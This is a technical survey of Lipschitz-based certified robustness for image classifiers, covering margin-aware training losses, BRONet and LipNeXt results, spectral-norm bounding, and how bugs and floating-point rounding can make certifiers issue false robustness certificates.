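Brau and colleagues use the term signed distance classifier for a network designed to output the signed distance to its decision boundary. In L2, the gradient of a signed distance has length 1 almost everywhere, though it may not exist at inputs equally close to two parts of the boundary. An ordinary 1-Lipschitz score only needs a gradient of length at most 1, and where the length is below 1, the score changes more slowly than the distance. If the gradient has length 0.5 all the way to the boundary, the boundary is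 at least twice the certified radius away. Conversely, Brau and colleagues note that a smooth score whose gradient has length 1 throughout an open region around the boundary equals the signed distance near it.

The gradient of such a score also gives the direction to the nearest adversarial example. If F(x) = 0.3, a step of length 0.3 against the gradient lands on the boundary, and no shorter step can reach it. An attacker can therefore find this example with one gradient instead of a search, but can't find one closer than the certified radius.

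Networks built from orthogonal layers come closer to this ideal because those layers preserve the length of every vector. Lai and colleagues explain that in BRONet, a layer with fewer outputs than inputs can still shorten some vectors. The network also pads its feature maps with zeros before each orthogonal convolution and usually crops the result, which loses a little more length. Certificates remain valid because both effects can only reduce changes, but a 1-Lipschitz bound doesn't account for the reduction. Lai and colleagues keep the padded edges in the ImageNet version and found that this helped. LipNeXt avoids cropping by wrapping features that pass one edge of the image around to the opposite edge. Hu and colleagues report that this works better than zero padding once the network also receives each feature's original position.

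## Training networks so that their margins certify larger radii

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the logits can change, but it doesn't ensure large margins between them. Dividing all the logits of a 1-Lipschitz network by 100 leaves its predictions unchanged and keeps it 1-Lipschitz, but a program that relies on the built-in constant of 1 then certifies radii a hundred times smaller. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins may give certificates that are "correct but close to zero".

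How much training enlarges margins depends on the scale at which the loss measures them. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss for a margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)). If the training program multiplies the logits by 100 before the softmax, a margin of 0.05 gives a loss of only 0.007, so enlarging the margin further would barely reduce the loss. The certified radius is then 0.05/√2 = 0.035, a quarter of the usual 36/255. Without the multiplication, the same margin gives a loss of 0.67, barely below the 0.69 for a tie, and training keeps enlarging the margin.

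Plain cross-entropy can therefore do better than the warning suggests. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai and colleagues used it to train a ten-layer orthogonal network on CIFAR-10 to a certified accuracy of 62.1% at 36/255. But the loss doesn't depend on the radius being certified. In a 1-Lipschitz network, certifying an image at 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2. Raising one image's margin from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore certifies it, while raising another's from 0.9 to 1.1 certifies nothing new at this radius. Yet the first change lowers the loss less than twice as much as the second.

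### Building the certificate into the logits

In Lipschitz-margin training (LMT), Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · c · L to the logit of every incorrect class before computing the loss, where c is the chosen radius and L is the joint Lipschitz constant. The correct class still has the largest logit after this shift only if its original margin exceeds √2 · c · L. This is the condition for certifying radius c, so training treats an image that is not certified at that radius as if it were misclassified.

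GloRo leaves the class logits unchanged and adds an extra output, which is the best rival's logit after the worst allowed change. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy and treats this output as the logit of a "not certified" class.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network assigns a cat photograph logits of 0.9 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and −0.2 for "ship". The margin is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28. If the target radius is 0.5, the shift is √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71.

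| Loss | Cat | Dog | Ship | Extra class | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary cross-entropy | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| LMT | 0.9 | 1.21 | 0.51 | | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| LMT, runner-up only | 0.9 | 1.21 | −0.2 | | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| GloRo | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.21 | 0.30 | 1.21 |

The "cat" logit is lower than the "dog" logit under LMT and lower than the extra class's logit under GloRo, so both losses go up. The GloRo row uses the joint constant, as Brau and colleagues do in their summary. Leino and colleagues instead add the two per-class constants, which would make the extra logit 1.5 if both constants were 1.

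The two losses differ in how strongly they push down each rival's logit, as measured by the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. Under LMT, the derivative is 0.45 for "dog" and 0.22 for "ship". Under GloRo, it is 0.60 for "dog" and 0.10 for "ship", because GloRo's extra logit rises and falls with the logit of the runner-up, "dog".

*Lightweight Lipschitz Margin Training for Certified Defense against Adversarial Examples* (Ono, Takahashi and Kakizaki, 2018) introduces the variant in the third row of the table, which shifts only the runner-up logit. The condition for certifying c is the same, because a correct logit that exceeds the shifted runner-up would also exceed every other logit if those were shifted. The paper found that LMT constrained the network too much. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, LMT classified 78.5% of test images correctly with a target radius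 of 0.2 and 70.0% with a target of 1, while the variant reached 93.6% and 91.2%. However, Ono and colleagues tested robustness with attacks and reported no certified accuracy, and LMT did slightly better against perturbations larger than 0.7.

When the Lipschitz constant isn't fixed, both losses also depend on L, so gradient descent can lower them by reducing L. This dependence removes the shortcut of scaling up the logits. Multiplying the three logits by 10 also multiplies L by 10, so the radius doesn't change. Ordinary cross-entropy still falls from 0.69 to 0.02, but the LMT loss rises from 1.11 to 3.1 because the "cat" logit is now ten times as far below the shifted "dog" logit. Scaling up lowers the LMT loss only for images that the network already certifies at c.

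Computing L during training adds about as much computation as one extra image per batch. Choosing c is harder. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that if c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

### Maximising the radius itself

Fazlyab and colleagues put the certified radius into the loss, a method they call certified radius maximization (CRM). They keep the cross-entropy and add a term that falls as the radius grows. This term applies only to images the network classifies correctly.

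The radius is the smallest of the pairwise ratios r_j = (F_y − F_j)/L_yj, so its gradient normally involves only one rival. They replace the minimum with a smooth version,

R_t = −(1/t) · log( Σ over j ≠ y of e^(−t · r_j) ),

where t is a positive number that controls the sharpness. The sum is at least its largest term, e^(−t · min r_j), and at most K − 1 times that term. Taking logarithms gives

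R_t ≤ min r_j ≤ R_t + log(K − 1)/t.

The soft minimum is therefore a valid certified radius, at most log(K − 1)/t below the exact minimum. In the earlier example with pairwise constants, "dog" gave a radius of 0.5 and "ship" gave 0.4. With t = 10, the soft minimum is 0.369, which is 0.031 below the exact minimum and within the bound of 0.069. About 73% of the gradient goes to the "ship" ratio and 27% to "dog", whereas with the exact minimum it would all go to "ship".

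With ten classes and t = 10, the error can reach 0.22, more than the test radius of 36/255. Keeping it below 0.01 takes t = 220, but such a sharp soft minimum again depends mostly on one rival class. Fazlyab and colleagues use the soft minimum only for training and certify with the exact minimum, so the error matters less. They also tried penalties that weight images near the boundary more heavily, and saw no significant gain over a linear penalty.

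The results depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, CRM's certified accuracy was 5.8 points above GloRo's and its clean accuracy was 2.2 points below. On Tiny-ImageNet, CRM had lower certified accuracy than GloRo (18.0% against 22.4%) and lower clean accuracy (24.0% against 35.5%). On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, Fazlyab and colleagues report a lead of 7.5 points over the best earlier method in their table, which lists GloRo at 50.1%. But the GloRo network that Leino and colleagues had trained came within 0.6 points of CRM.

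### Offset and temperature

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the LMT shift is a fixed number, √2 · c. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so subtracting this number from the correct logit has the same effect as adding it to every rival. Prach and Lampert's loss, as Brau and colleagues describe it, does this with an offset m and adds a temperature T:

loss = T · cross-entropy(softmax((F(x) − m · e_y)/T), y),

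where y is the true class. A typical offset is √2 · ε. With T = 1, this is LMT.

The temperature T controls how sharply the loss distinguishes images whose margins have reached the offset m from those whose margins haven't. With two classes and an image whose margin is 0.2 above the offset, the loss pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.45 at T = 1 but only 0.12 at T = 0.1, out of a maximum of 1. As T approaches zero, the loss becomes the hinge loss, max(0, m − margin), which doesn't push this image's margin up at all. At a high temperature, training keeps enlarging margins that are already large. According to Brau and colleagues, this raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

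EMMA, a 2023 loss from the group that later built LipNeXt, varies the offset from image to image. Published summaries differ on how it does this. Lai and colleagues write that it adjusts all the rival logits dynamically before computing the cross-entropy. Brau and colleagues write that the offset depends on the runner-up, so training requires a large radius only against the class that is close. In both accounts the offset depends on the current logits, while LMT adds the same amount to every rival on every image.

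### Logit annealing

Singla and colleagues had proposed certificate regularization, which enlarges margins more directly by subtracting γ · max(margin, 0) from the cross-entropy. Lai and colleagues object that its gradient tends to infinity as the probability of the correct class approaches one. That is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but the gradient with respect to the margin has constant size γ for every correctly classified image. The actual, milder drawback is that the term pushes just as hard on images that already have large margins. With γ = 0.5 and a margin of 2, for example, it pushes about four times as hard as two-class cross-entropy does.

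Their own loss for BRONet, logit annealing, fades out on such images. It starts from the loss with offset and temperature and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the probability p of the correct class grows:

loss = −T · (1 − p)^β · log p.

Here p comes from the softmax after subtracting the offset and dividing by T. The settings are T = 0.75, β = 5 and an offset of 2. With two classes, the factor (1 − p)^β is 0.71 at a margin of zero, 0.53 at a margin of 0.5, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2. A margin of 2 in a 1-Lipschitz network would certify a radius of 1.41, ten times 36/255, so the offset isn't a realistic target here.

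The reasoning is that a Lipschitz network can't give every image a large margin, so it shouldn't use its limited capacity on the easy ones. Lai and colleagues support this with a theorem that the average margin loss on the training images is at least the error rate minus a sampling term and twice the network's Rademacher complexity (a measure of how well such networks could fit random labels). But the only upper bound they give on this complexity for a 1-Lipschitz network is the average L2 norm of the images divided by the margin at which the loss reaches zero. A uniformly grey CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 28, so even for a margin of 2, the complexity could be as high as 14, and the theorem would give only a negative lower bound on the loss. Their experiment is more convincing, because no training image reached a margin above 2 even when they increased γ.

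On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with plain cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii had the largest variance with certificate regularization, as one would expect if it mostly enlarges margins that are already large.

### Which constant each paper uses

Reported accuracies depend on the certificate as well as on training. Suppose a network's per-class constants and joint constant are all 1, and an image has a margin of 0.28. Dividing the margin by √2 gives a radius of 0.198, which passes the test at 36/255 (about 0.141), while dividing it by the sum of two per-class constants gives 0.140, which just fails.

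| Method | Constant in the training loss | Constant in the reported certificates |
|---|---|---|
| LMT | √2 times the joint constant | pairwise, from differences of last-layer rows |
| GloRo | sum of two per-class constants | the same |
| CRM | pairwise, with LipLT | the same |
| BRONet | fixed offset, combined with EMMA | pairwise, with last-layer rows of length 1 |
| LipNeXt | EMMA | a separate bound for each rival |

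Lai and colleagues give margin/(√2 · L) as the certificate in their main text, but they write in the appendix that BRONet uses the bound for a normalized last layer. With ten classes, the root mean square of that layer's pairwise constants is at most 1.49, so the average denominator is at most slightly above √2. Hu and colleagues define LipNeXt's radius as the smallest over K − 1 two-class problems but don't give a formula for the last layer's constant in each one. Small differences between papers may therefore come partly from the denominators, though none of this makes a certificate invalid.

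### Results from BRONet and LipNeXt

BRONet builds most of its layers from matrices of the form I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which are orthogonal for any V whose columns are linearly independent. LipNeXt instead changes the optimizer so that each update keeps the matrices orthogonal. It also replaces convolutions with a step that shifts some features to neighbouring positions in the image. This keeps computation low enough to train networks with billions of parameters.

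| Network | Dataset | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Parameters | Generated training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 68 million | none |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 64 million | none |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 68 million | 4 million |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 512 million | yes |
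| BRONet | CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 68 million | 1 million |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 512 million | yes |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 86 million | 2 million |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 2 billion | none |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 2 billion | none |

At about the same size and without generated images, the two networks are within a point of each other on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, LipNeXt leads by only half a point at 36/255, with more than twenty times as many parameters but no generated images.

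### Clean accuracy against radius

The last two rows compare two networks of the same 2-billion-parameter design, which Hu and colleagues trained for different test radii. Each time, they set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Raising the test radius from 36/255 to 1 reduced clean accuracy by 16 points, leaving it a fraction of a point below the other network's certified accuracy at 36/255.

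In Hu and colleagues' comparison of networks trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, Prach and Lampert's largest AOL network, from 2022, still has the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million parameters | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
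| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

AOL and LipNeXt differ in both architecture and loss, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. The two LipNeXt networks make a cleaner comparison. Quadrupling the number of parameters improved clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but reduced certified accuracy at 108/255. The ranking of two networks can therefore reverse from one radius to another.

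Some of the decline at large radii comes from the certificate. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on a smaller BRONet. Between radii of 36/255 and 108/255, accuracy under attack fell from 76.1% to 62.6%, while certified accuracy fell from 69.9% to 40.4%. So for up to 22% of the test images, the prediction may be correct and stable at the larger radius even though the certificate doesn't cover it.

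### More training images

When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without adding data, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network has large margins on the training images but not on new ones.

The usual remedy is to add images generated by a diffusion model to the training set. For the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Clean accuracy also rose, by 3.2 points. With the generated images, doubling the network to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy further at every radius.

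BRONet gained 7.7 points at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, 8.9 on CIFAR-100 and 3.1 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain may be smaller because ImageNet already has over a million real images, so the 2 million generated ones are a proportionally much smaller addition.

Prach and Lampert measured how certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on training set size. Brau and colleagues summarise the relationship as logarithmic, with each doubling of the training set adding about 5%. If that means percentage points, each 5-point gain requires twice as many additional images as the last.

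The rule doesn't carry over directly to generated images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so adding 4 million doubles the dataset more than six times, and the rule predicts a gain of about 30 points. BRONet gained only 7.7 points, about what the rule predicts for one and a half doublings. Generated images may improve a network less than new photographs would, or a network of BRONet's size may not be able to use so many.

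### How much comes from the loss

In the best ablation, Lai and colleagues changed an earlier network, LiResNet, into BRONet one step at a time on ImageNet, without generated images. One step replaced a learned downsampling layer with pooling that preserves the L2 norm.

| Logit annealing | New pooling | BRO layers | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
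| no | no | no | 47.3% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| yes | no | no | 47.8% | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 48.8% | 37.1% | 18.8% |
| yes | yes | yes | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| no | yes | yes | 48.8% | 36.4% | 17.5% |

At a radius of 36/255, the loss adds 1.3 points to the old architecture and 1.2 to the new one, while the two architectural changes together add 1.0 or 1.1, depending on the loss. At 108/255, the loss adds about 2 points and the architectural changes add less than 1.

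On CIFAR-10 the loss contributes less. For the larger BRONet, logit annealing raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points at 36/255 and lowered it by 0.5 at 108/255. With 4 million generated images, adding it to LiResNet left certified accuracy unchanged at 36/255 and raised it by 1.1 points at 108/255. These comparisons measure the change from one margin-aware loss to another, because LiResNet already used EMMA. On the small ten-layer network, replacing plain cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at 36/255 and 3.4 at 108/255, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

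It is less clear that the annealing itself causes these gains. Lai and colleagues varied β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100. As the annealing became stronger, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%, and at 108/255 it fell from 17.2% to 16.1%. They give no result for β = 0, which would remove the annealing and leave only the offset and temperature. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy may come from those two components, which Prach and Lampert had already introduced.

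The choice of orthogonal layer also makes a modest difference. With the same loss and generated images, and LiResNet's overall design, seven kinds of Lipschitz layer gave certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10. The layer with the lowest accuracy needs so much memory that the network's backbone had only two of them instead of twelve.

LipNeXt uses the same EMMA loss as LiResNet, so its improvements can't come from a new loss. With 64 million parameters, it beats the 83-million-parameter LiResNet by 1.4 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, without generated images. Removing the shifts between neighbouring positions from the 256-million-parameter version cuts certified accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network can then hardly combine information from different parts of the image. Replacing its activation function with MinMax lowers certified accuracy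 by only 0.5 points.

Size had a larger effect on ImageNet. In Hu and colleagues' tests on 400 of its classes at a radius of 1, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width of 2,048 raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

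## When the computed radius is wrong

The certificate's proof assumes that the Lipschitz bound in the denominator is a true upper bound and that the network computes exactly the function in the proof. Working programs have violated both assumptions and returned wrong radii.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

A program that bounds a network's Lipschitz constant layer by layer needs the spectral norm of each weight matrix M, and usually estimates it with the power method. The method starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which M stretches the final vector. Each replacement usually turns v closer to the direction that M stretches most.

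The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector, so an estimate computed from the stretch of one vector can't exceed it. If the program stops before the estimate converges, the Lipschitz constant is too small and the certified radius is too large.

For example, suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 5 and its second by 4, so its spectral norm is 5, and the margin between two classes is the layer's first output plus a fixed number. If the margin is 1 at the input, lowering the first input by 0.2 brings it to zero, so the true radius is 0.2. If the power method starts at v = (1, 2), one step gives (25, 32), which has length 40.6. The layer maps this vector to (125, 128), which has length 178.9. The estimated spectral norm is therefore 178.9/40.6 = 4.41, and the computed radius is 1/4.41 = 0.227, although a perturbation of 0.21 can change the prediction.

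Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for this purpose. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After k steps, the program computes the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of the squared entries) and takes the square root k times to undo the squaring. The Frobenius norm is also the root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be less than the largest singular value, and the result is an upper bound after any number of steps. In the example, one step gives a matrix with 25 and 16 on its diagonal. Its Frobenius norm is 29.7, and the square root of that gives an upper bound of 5.45.

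| Steps | Power estimate | Radius | Gram bound | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.22 | 0.237 | 6.40 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 4.41 | 0.227 | 5.45 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 4.62 | 0.216 | 5.10 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 4.80 | 0.208 | 5.01 | 0.1997 |
| 4 | 4.91 | 0.204 | 5.0001 | 0.199995 |

Gram iteration also converges faster than the power method, because each squaring makes the largest singular value more dominant. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, its error fell to numerical zero in fewer than 12 steps, while the power method had not converged after 2,000.

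Running the power method for more steps doesn't always correct its estimate. If it starts at (0, 1) in the example, v never changes direction and the estimate stays at 4. Errors also compound across layers. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 2% too low, the product is 18% too low and the radius is 22% too large.

A safety factor isn't reliable either. Adding 10% to the one-step estimate in the example gives 4.85, which is still below 5. *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm* (Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a power estimate from a random start is still too small after it is multiplied by a safety factor. The bound depends on the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. For a stable rank of 10, a single pass would need a safety factor of about 240 to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%.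 The paper proposes a better estimator for programs that can only multiply vectors by the matrix and can't read its entries, but that estimate is also an upper bound only with a chosen probability.

Gram iteration needs the whole matrix, and the matrix entries grow quickly. After 12 steps, the 5 in the example would become 5^4096, a number with 2,863 digits. Programs therefore rescale the matrix at every step and undo the rescaling at the end. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) warns that the result may not be an upper bound if the program doesn't undo the rescaling.

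For a convolution that wraps around the edges of the image, a Fourier transform splits the layer's matrix into many small blocks, and the largest of their Gram bounds is a bound for the whole layer. This decomposition doesn't hold for convolutions that pad the image with zeros, so a program can't reuse the result unchanged for them.

### Flaws in GloRo's code

The GloRo code of Leino and colleagues uses the power method, and Tobler and colleagues found another reason it could return constants that were too small. The program should divide v by its length after each step. To avoid dividing by zero, GloRo first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length, which is harmless unless the length is tiny.

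Tobler and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵. One step shrinks a vector of length 1 to length 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing the result by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹ gives a vector of length 0.09 instead of 1. GloRo's final estimate for the layer is 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

An attacker can make the error much larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The changes cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constants stay essentially unchanged. But GloRo applies the power method only to the layers before the last, so its estimate for the shrunken layer eventually falls far below the true norm. If that layer starts with a norm of 4, about 17 halvings reduce v's length after a step to about 10⁻⁹, the size of the added term.

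GloRo computed a certified accuracy of 98.42% for the altered network at an L2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so at most 1,318 of the 10,000 test images can be robust. Someone could publish such a network and invite users to confirm its robustness with GloRo's code.

With even smaller weights, the computed constants are exactly zero. Tobler and colleagues built a two-class network with weights of about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ and −1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, near the lower limit of the 32-bit format. The true pairwise constant is 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸, but GloRo computed zero and certified every output at every radius.

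A separate bug causes the false certificates for outputs whose logits are all equal. To find the strongest rival, the code excludes the predicted class by value instead of by position, so it sets every logit that ties for the largest to minus infinity. If all the logits are equal, no rival remains and the program accepts any radius. For an output such as (2, 2, 0), it would skip the tied second class and compare the first class only with the third.

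### A verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code provably meets its specification. Under their specification, the program may accept an output at radius ε only if every input that produces that output is robust at ε. The program therefore needs only the logits, not the image.

The certifier first computes the pairwise constants from the differences between last-layer rows, using Gram bounds for the earlier layers. It then applies the strict margin test described earlier.

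The certifier uses exact fractions, so its arithmetic involves no hidden rounding. Most square roots aren't fractions, so it approximates them with Heron's method, which starts above the root of x and repeatedly replaces the current guess r with the average of r and x/r. For the square root of 2, the first four guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216. These are all too large, so the certifier can stop at any of them and still have an upper bound.

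Exact fractions would also grow longer with every matrix product. The program therefore cuts each entry to 16 decimal places after every Gram step and increases the norm by a bound on the resulting error. The proof takes a few standard results as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

Tobler and colleagues tested it on three networks that they had trained with GloRo.

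| Dataset | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, GloRo's code | Certified accuracy, verified | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.41% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.57% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.17% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Once the constants are ready, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing text. The largest difference was on CIFAR-10, where GloRo's code certified only 0.3% more of the test images than the verified program did. Using the verified program therefore reduces certified accuracy by almost nothing here. The close agreement also suggests that GloRo's code did little harm on these normally trained networks. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training, but recommend a verified certifier for networks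 in safety-critical use.

The CIFAR-10 accuracy is low mostly because the certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, while the best certified networks use convolutions or similar operations.

### Rounding in the certifier and in the network

Exact fractions solve only part of the rounding problem. They prevent rounding errors in the certifier's own calculations. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes adversarial examples that fall inside certified radii because of such errors. The attacks worked even on linear classifiers, whose radius formula is exact and so leaves no slack to absorb an error. The paper's remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up.

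The network's own arithmetic also introduces rounding errors. Most networks run in float32, which keeps 24 binary digits, so rounding can change the result of a single operation by up to one part in 17 million. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it may not hold for the rounded network that the user runs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then searched near the weakest point in the permitted ball for an image that rounding would push across the boundary. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same networks and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

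CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did not certify any of the dimmed MNIST images because its bounds were too loose for such borderline cases. To make it produce a false certificate, Jia and Rinard had to design a network for the purpose. Lipschitz certificates are also loose, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that their slack doesn't always absorb rounding errors.

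### Why a larger constant doesn't help

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates (x + 100) − 100. In exact arithmetic the answer is x, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. With rounding, x = 0.499 gives 100.499, which rounds to 100, so the answer is 0. But x = 0.501 gives 100.501, which rounds to 101, so the answer is 1. The input changed by 0.002 and the output by 1, a rate of 500. Pairs of inputs closer to 0.5, one on each side, give even higher rates, so the rounded calculation has no finite Lipschitz constant.

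As Murray points out, a network in floating point has the same problem. Two inputs can be almost identical and still fall on opposite sides of a rounding step, which leaves a gap between their outputs that doesn't shrink with the distance between the inputs. (A real format has only finitely many numbers, so some astronomically large constant would technically cover every jump, but it would certify nothing useful.)

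Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let m(x) be the exact margin over some rival class j, and m̂(x) the margin between the logits that the computer produces. Suppose that rounding changes the margin by at most E₀ at x and by at most E_ε anywhere in the ball of radius ε. For any x′ in the ball:

- m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ε, by the rounding bound at x′.
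- m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L_yj · ε, by the Lipschitz bound for the exact network.
- m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E₀, by the rounding bound at x.

Together these give m̂(x′) ≥ m̂(x) − L_yj · ε − E₀ − E_ε. The computed prediction therefore stays the same throughout the ball if, for every rival,

m̂(x) > L_yj · ε + E₀ + E_ε.

In the earlier example, "cat" led "dog" by 1.5 with a pairwise constant of 3, which gave a radius of 0.5 against "dog". If the two allowances add up to 0.06, the radius falls to (1.5 − 0.06)/3 = 0.48. If they add up to 1.5 or more, the test can't certify any radius.

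To compute the allowances, Murray bounds the error layer by layer. For a layer with weight matrix W, n inputs and no biases, the bound is approximately

new error ≤ ‖W‖ · old error + (n + 1) · u · ‖|W|‖ · r.

In this bound, u is the largest relative error of one operation, |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value, and r is a bound on the length of the layer's input vector. The first term is the error from earlier layers after W has stretched it, and the second is the rounding error this layer adds. A separate check rules out overflow, where a result becomes too large for the format.

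In the last layer, the allowance for rounding error depends on the length of |w_y| + |w_j| rather than that of w_y − w_j. Terms shared by two logits cancel in the pairwise Lipschitz constant, but their rounding errors need not cancel, because the computer rounds each logit separately.

### Where false certificates occur

Murray searched for counterexamples to the verified certifier on the same three networks, now running in float32. Starting from test images, Murray first looked for certified points with a differently classified point inside their radius, and stopped after finding 30 for each network. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. They grow with the rounding error, reaching 9 × 10⁻³ in the 16-bit format float16.

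The second search used the unmodified test images and the radii in the table above. For each certified image, PGD searched for another image with ordinary 8-bit pixel values that the float32 network classified differently. It found none. An attack can't prove that there are none, but there is good reason to expect few, because rounding errors can refute a certificate only if they exceed both the slack with which the image passed the test and the looseness of the Lipschitz bound.

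That protection disappears if someone alters the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then set the output biases to cancel the effect. This is the (x + 100) − 100 calculation on a larger scale. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors remain after the large values cancel. The errors grew by a factor of about a million. The Lipschitz constants didn't change, because they don't depend on biases.

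The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before the change. The exact-arithmetic certifier accepted 9,549 images at a radius of 0.3, and the search found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). These are minimum counts, since the search may have missed some. The test with the rounding allowance rejected every known counterexample and certified nothing on the altered networks at these radii.

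### The cost of allowing for rounding

The allowance also removes some true certificates. Murray measured this loss on six float32 networks. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements, and its radius is in standardised units.

| Dataset | L2 radius | Certified accuracy, exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding allowance | With allowance and measurements |
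|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The loss is 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points on five of the datasets and 19 points on CIFAR-10. The allowance grows with the length of the input vector, while the Lipschitz term grows with the radius ε. The input is about 207 times as long as the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times as long on the 62-class EMNIST task, so the average allowance is slightly larger than the average Lipschitz term on CIFAR-10 but only 8% of it on EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the larger loss on CIFAR-10, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 0.8 points.

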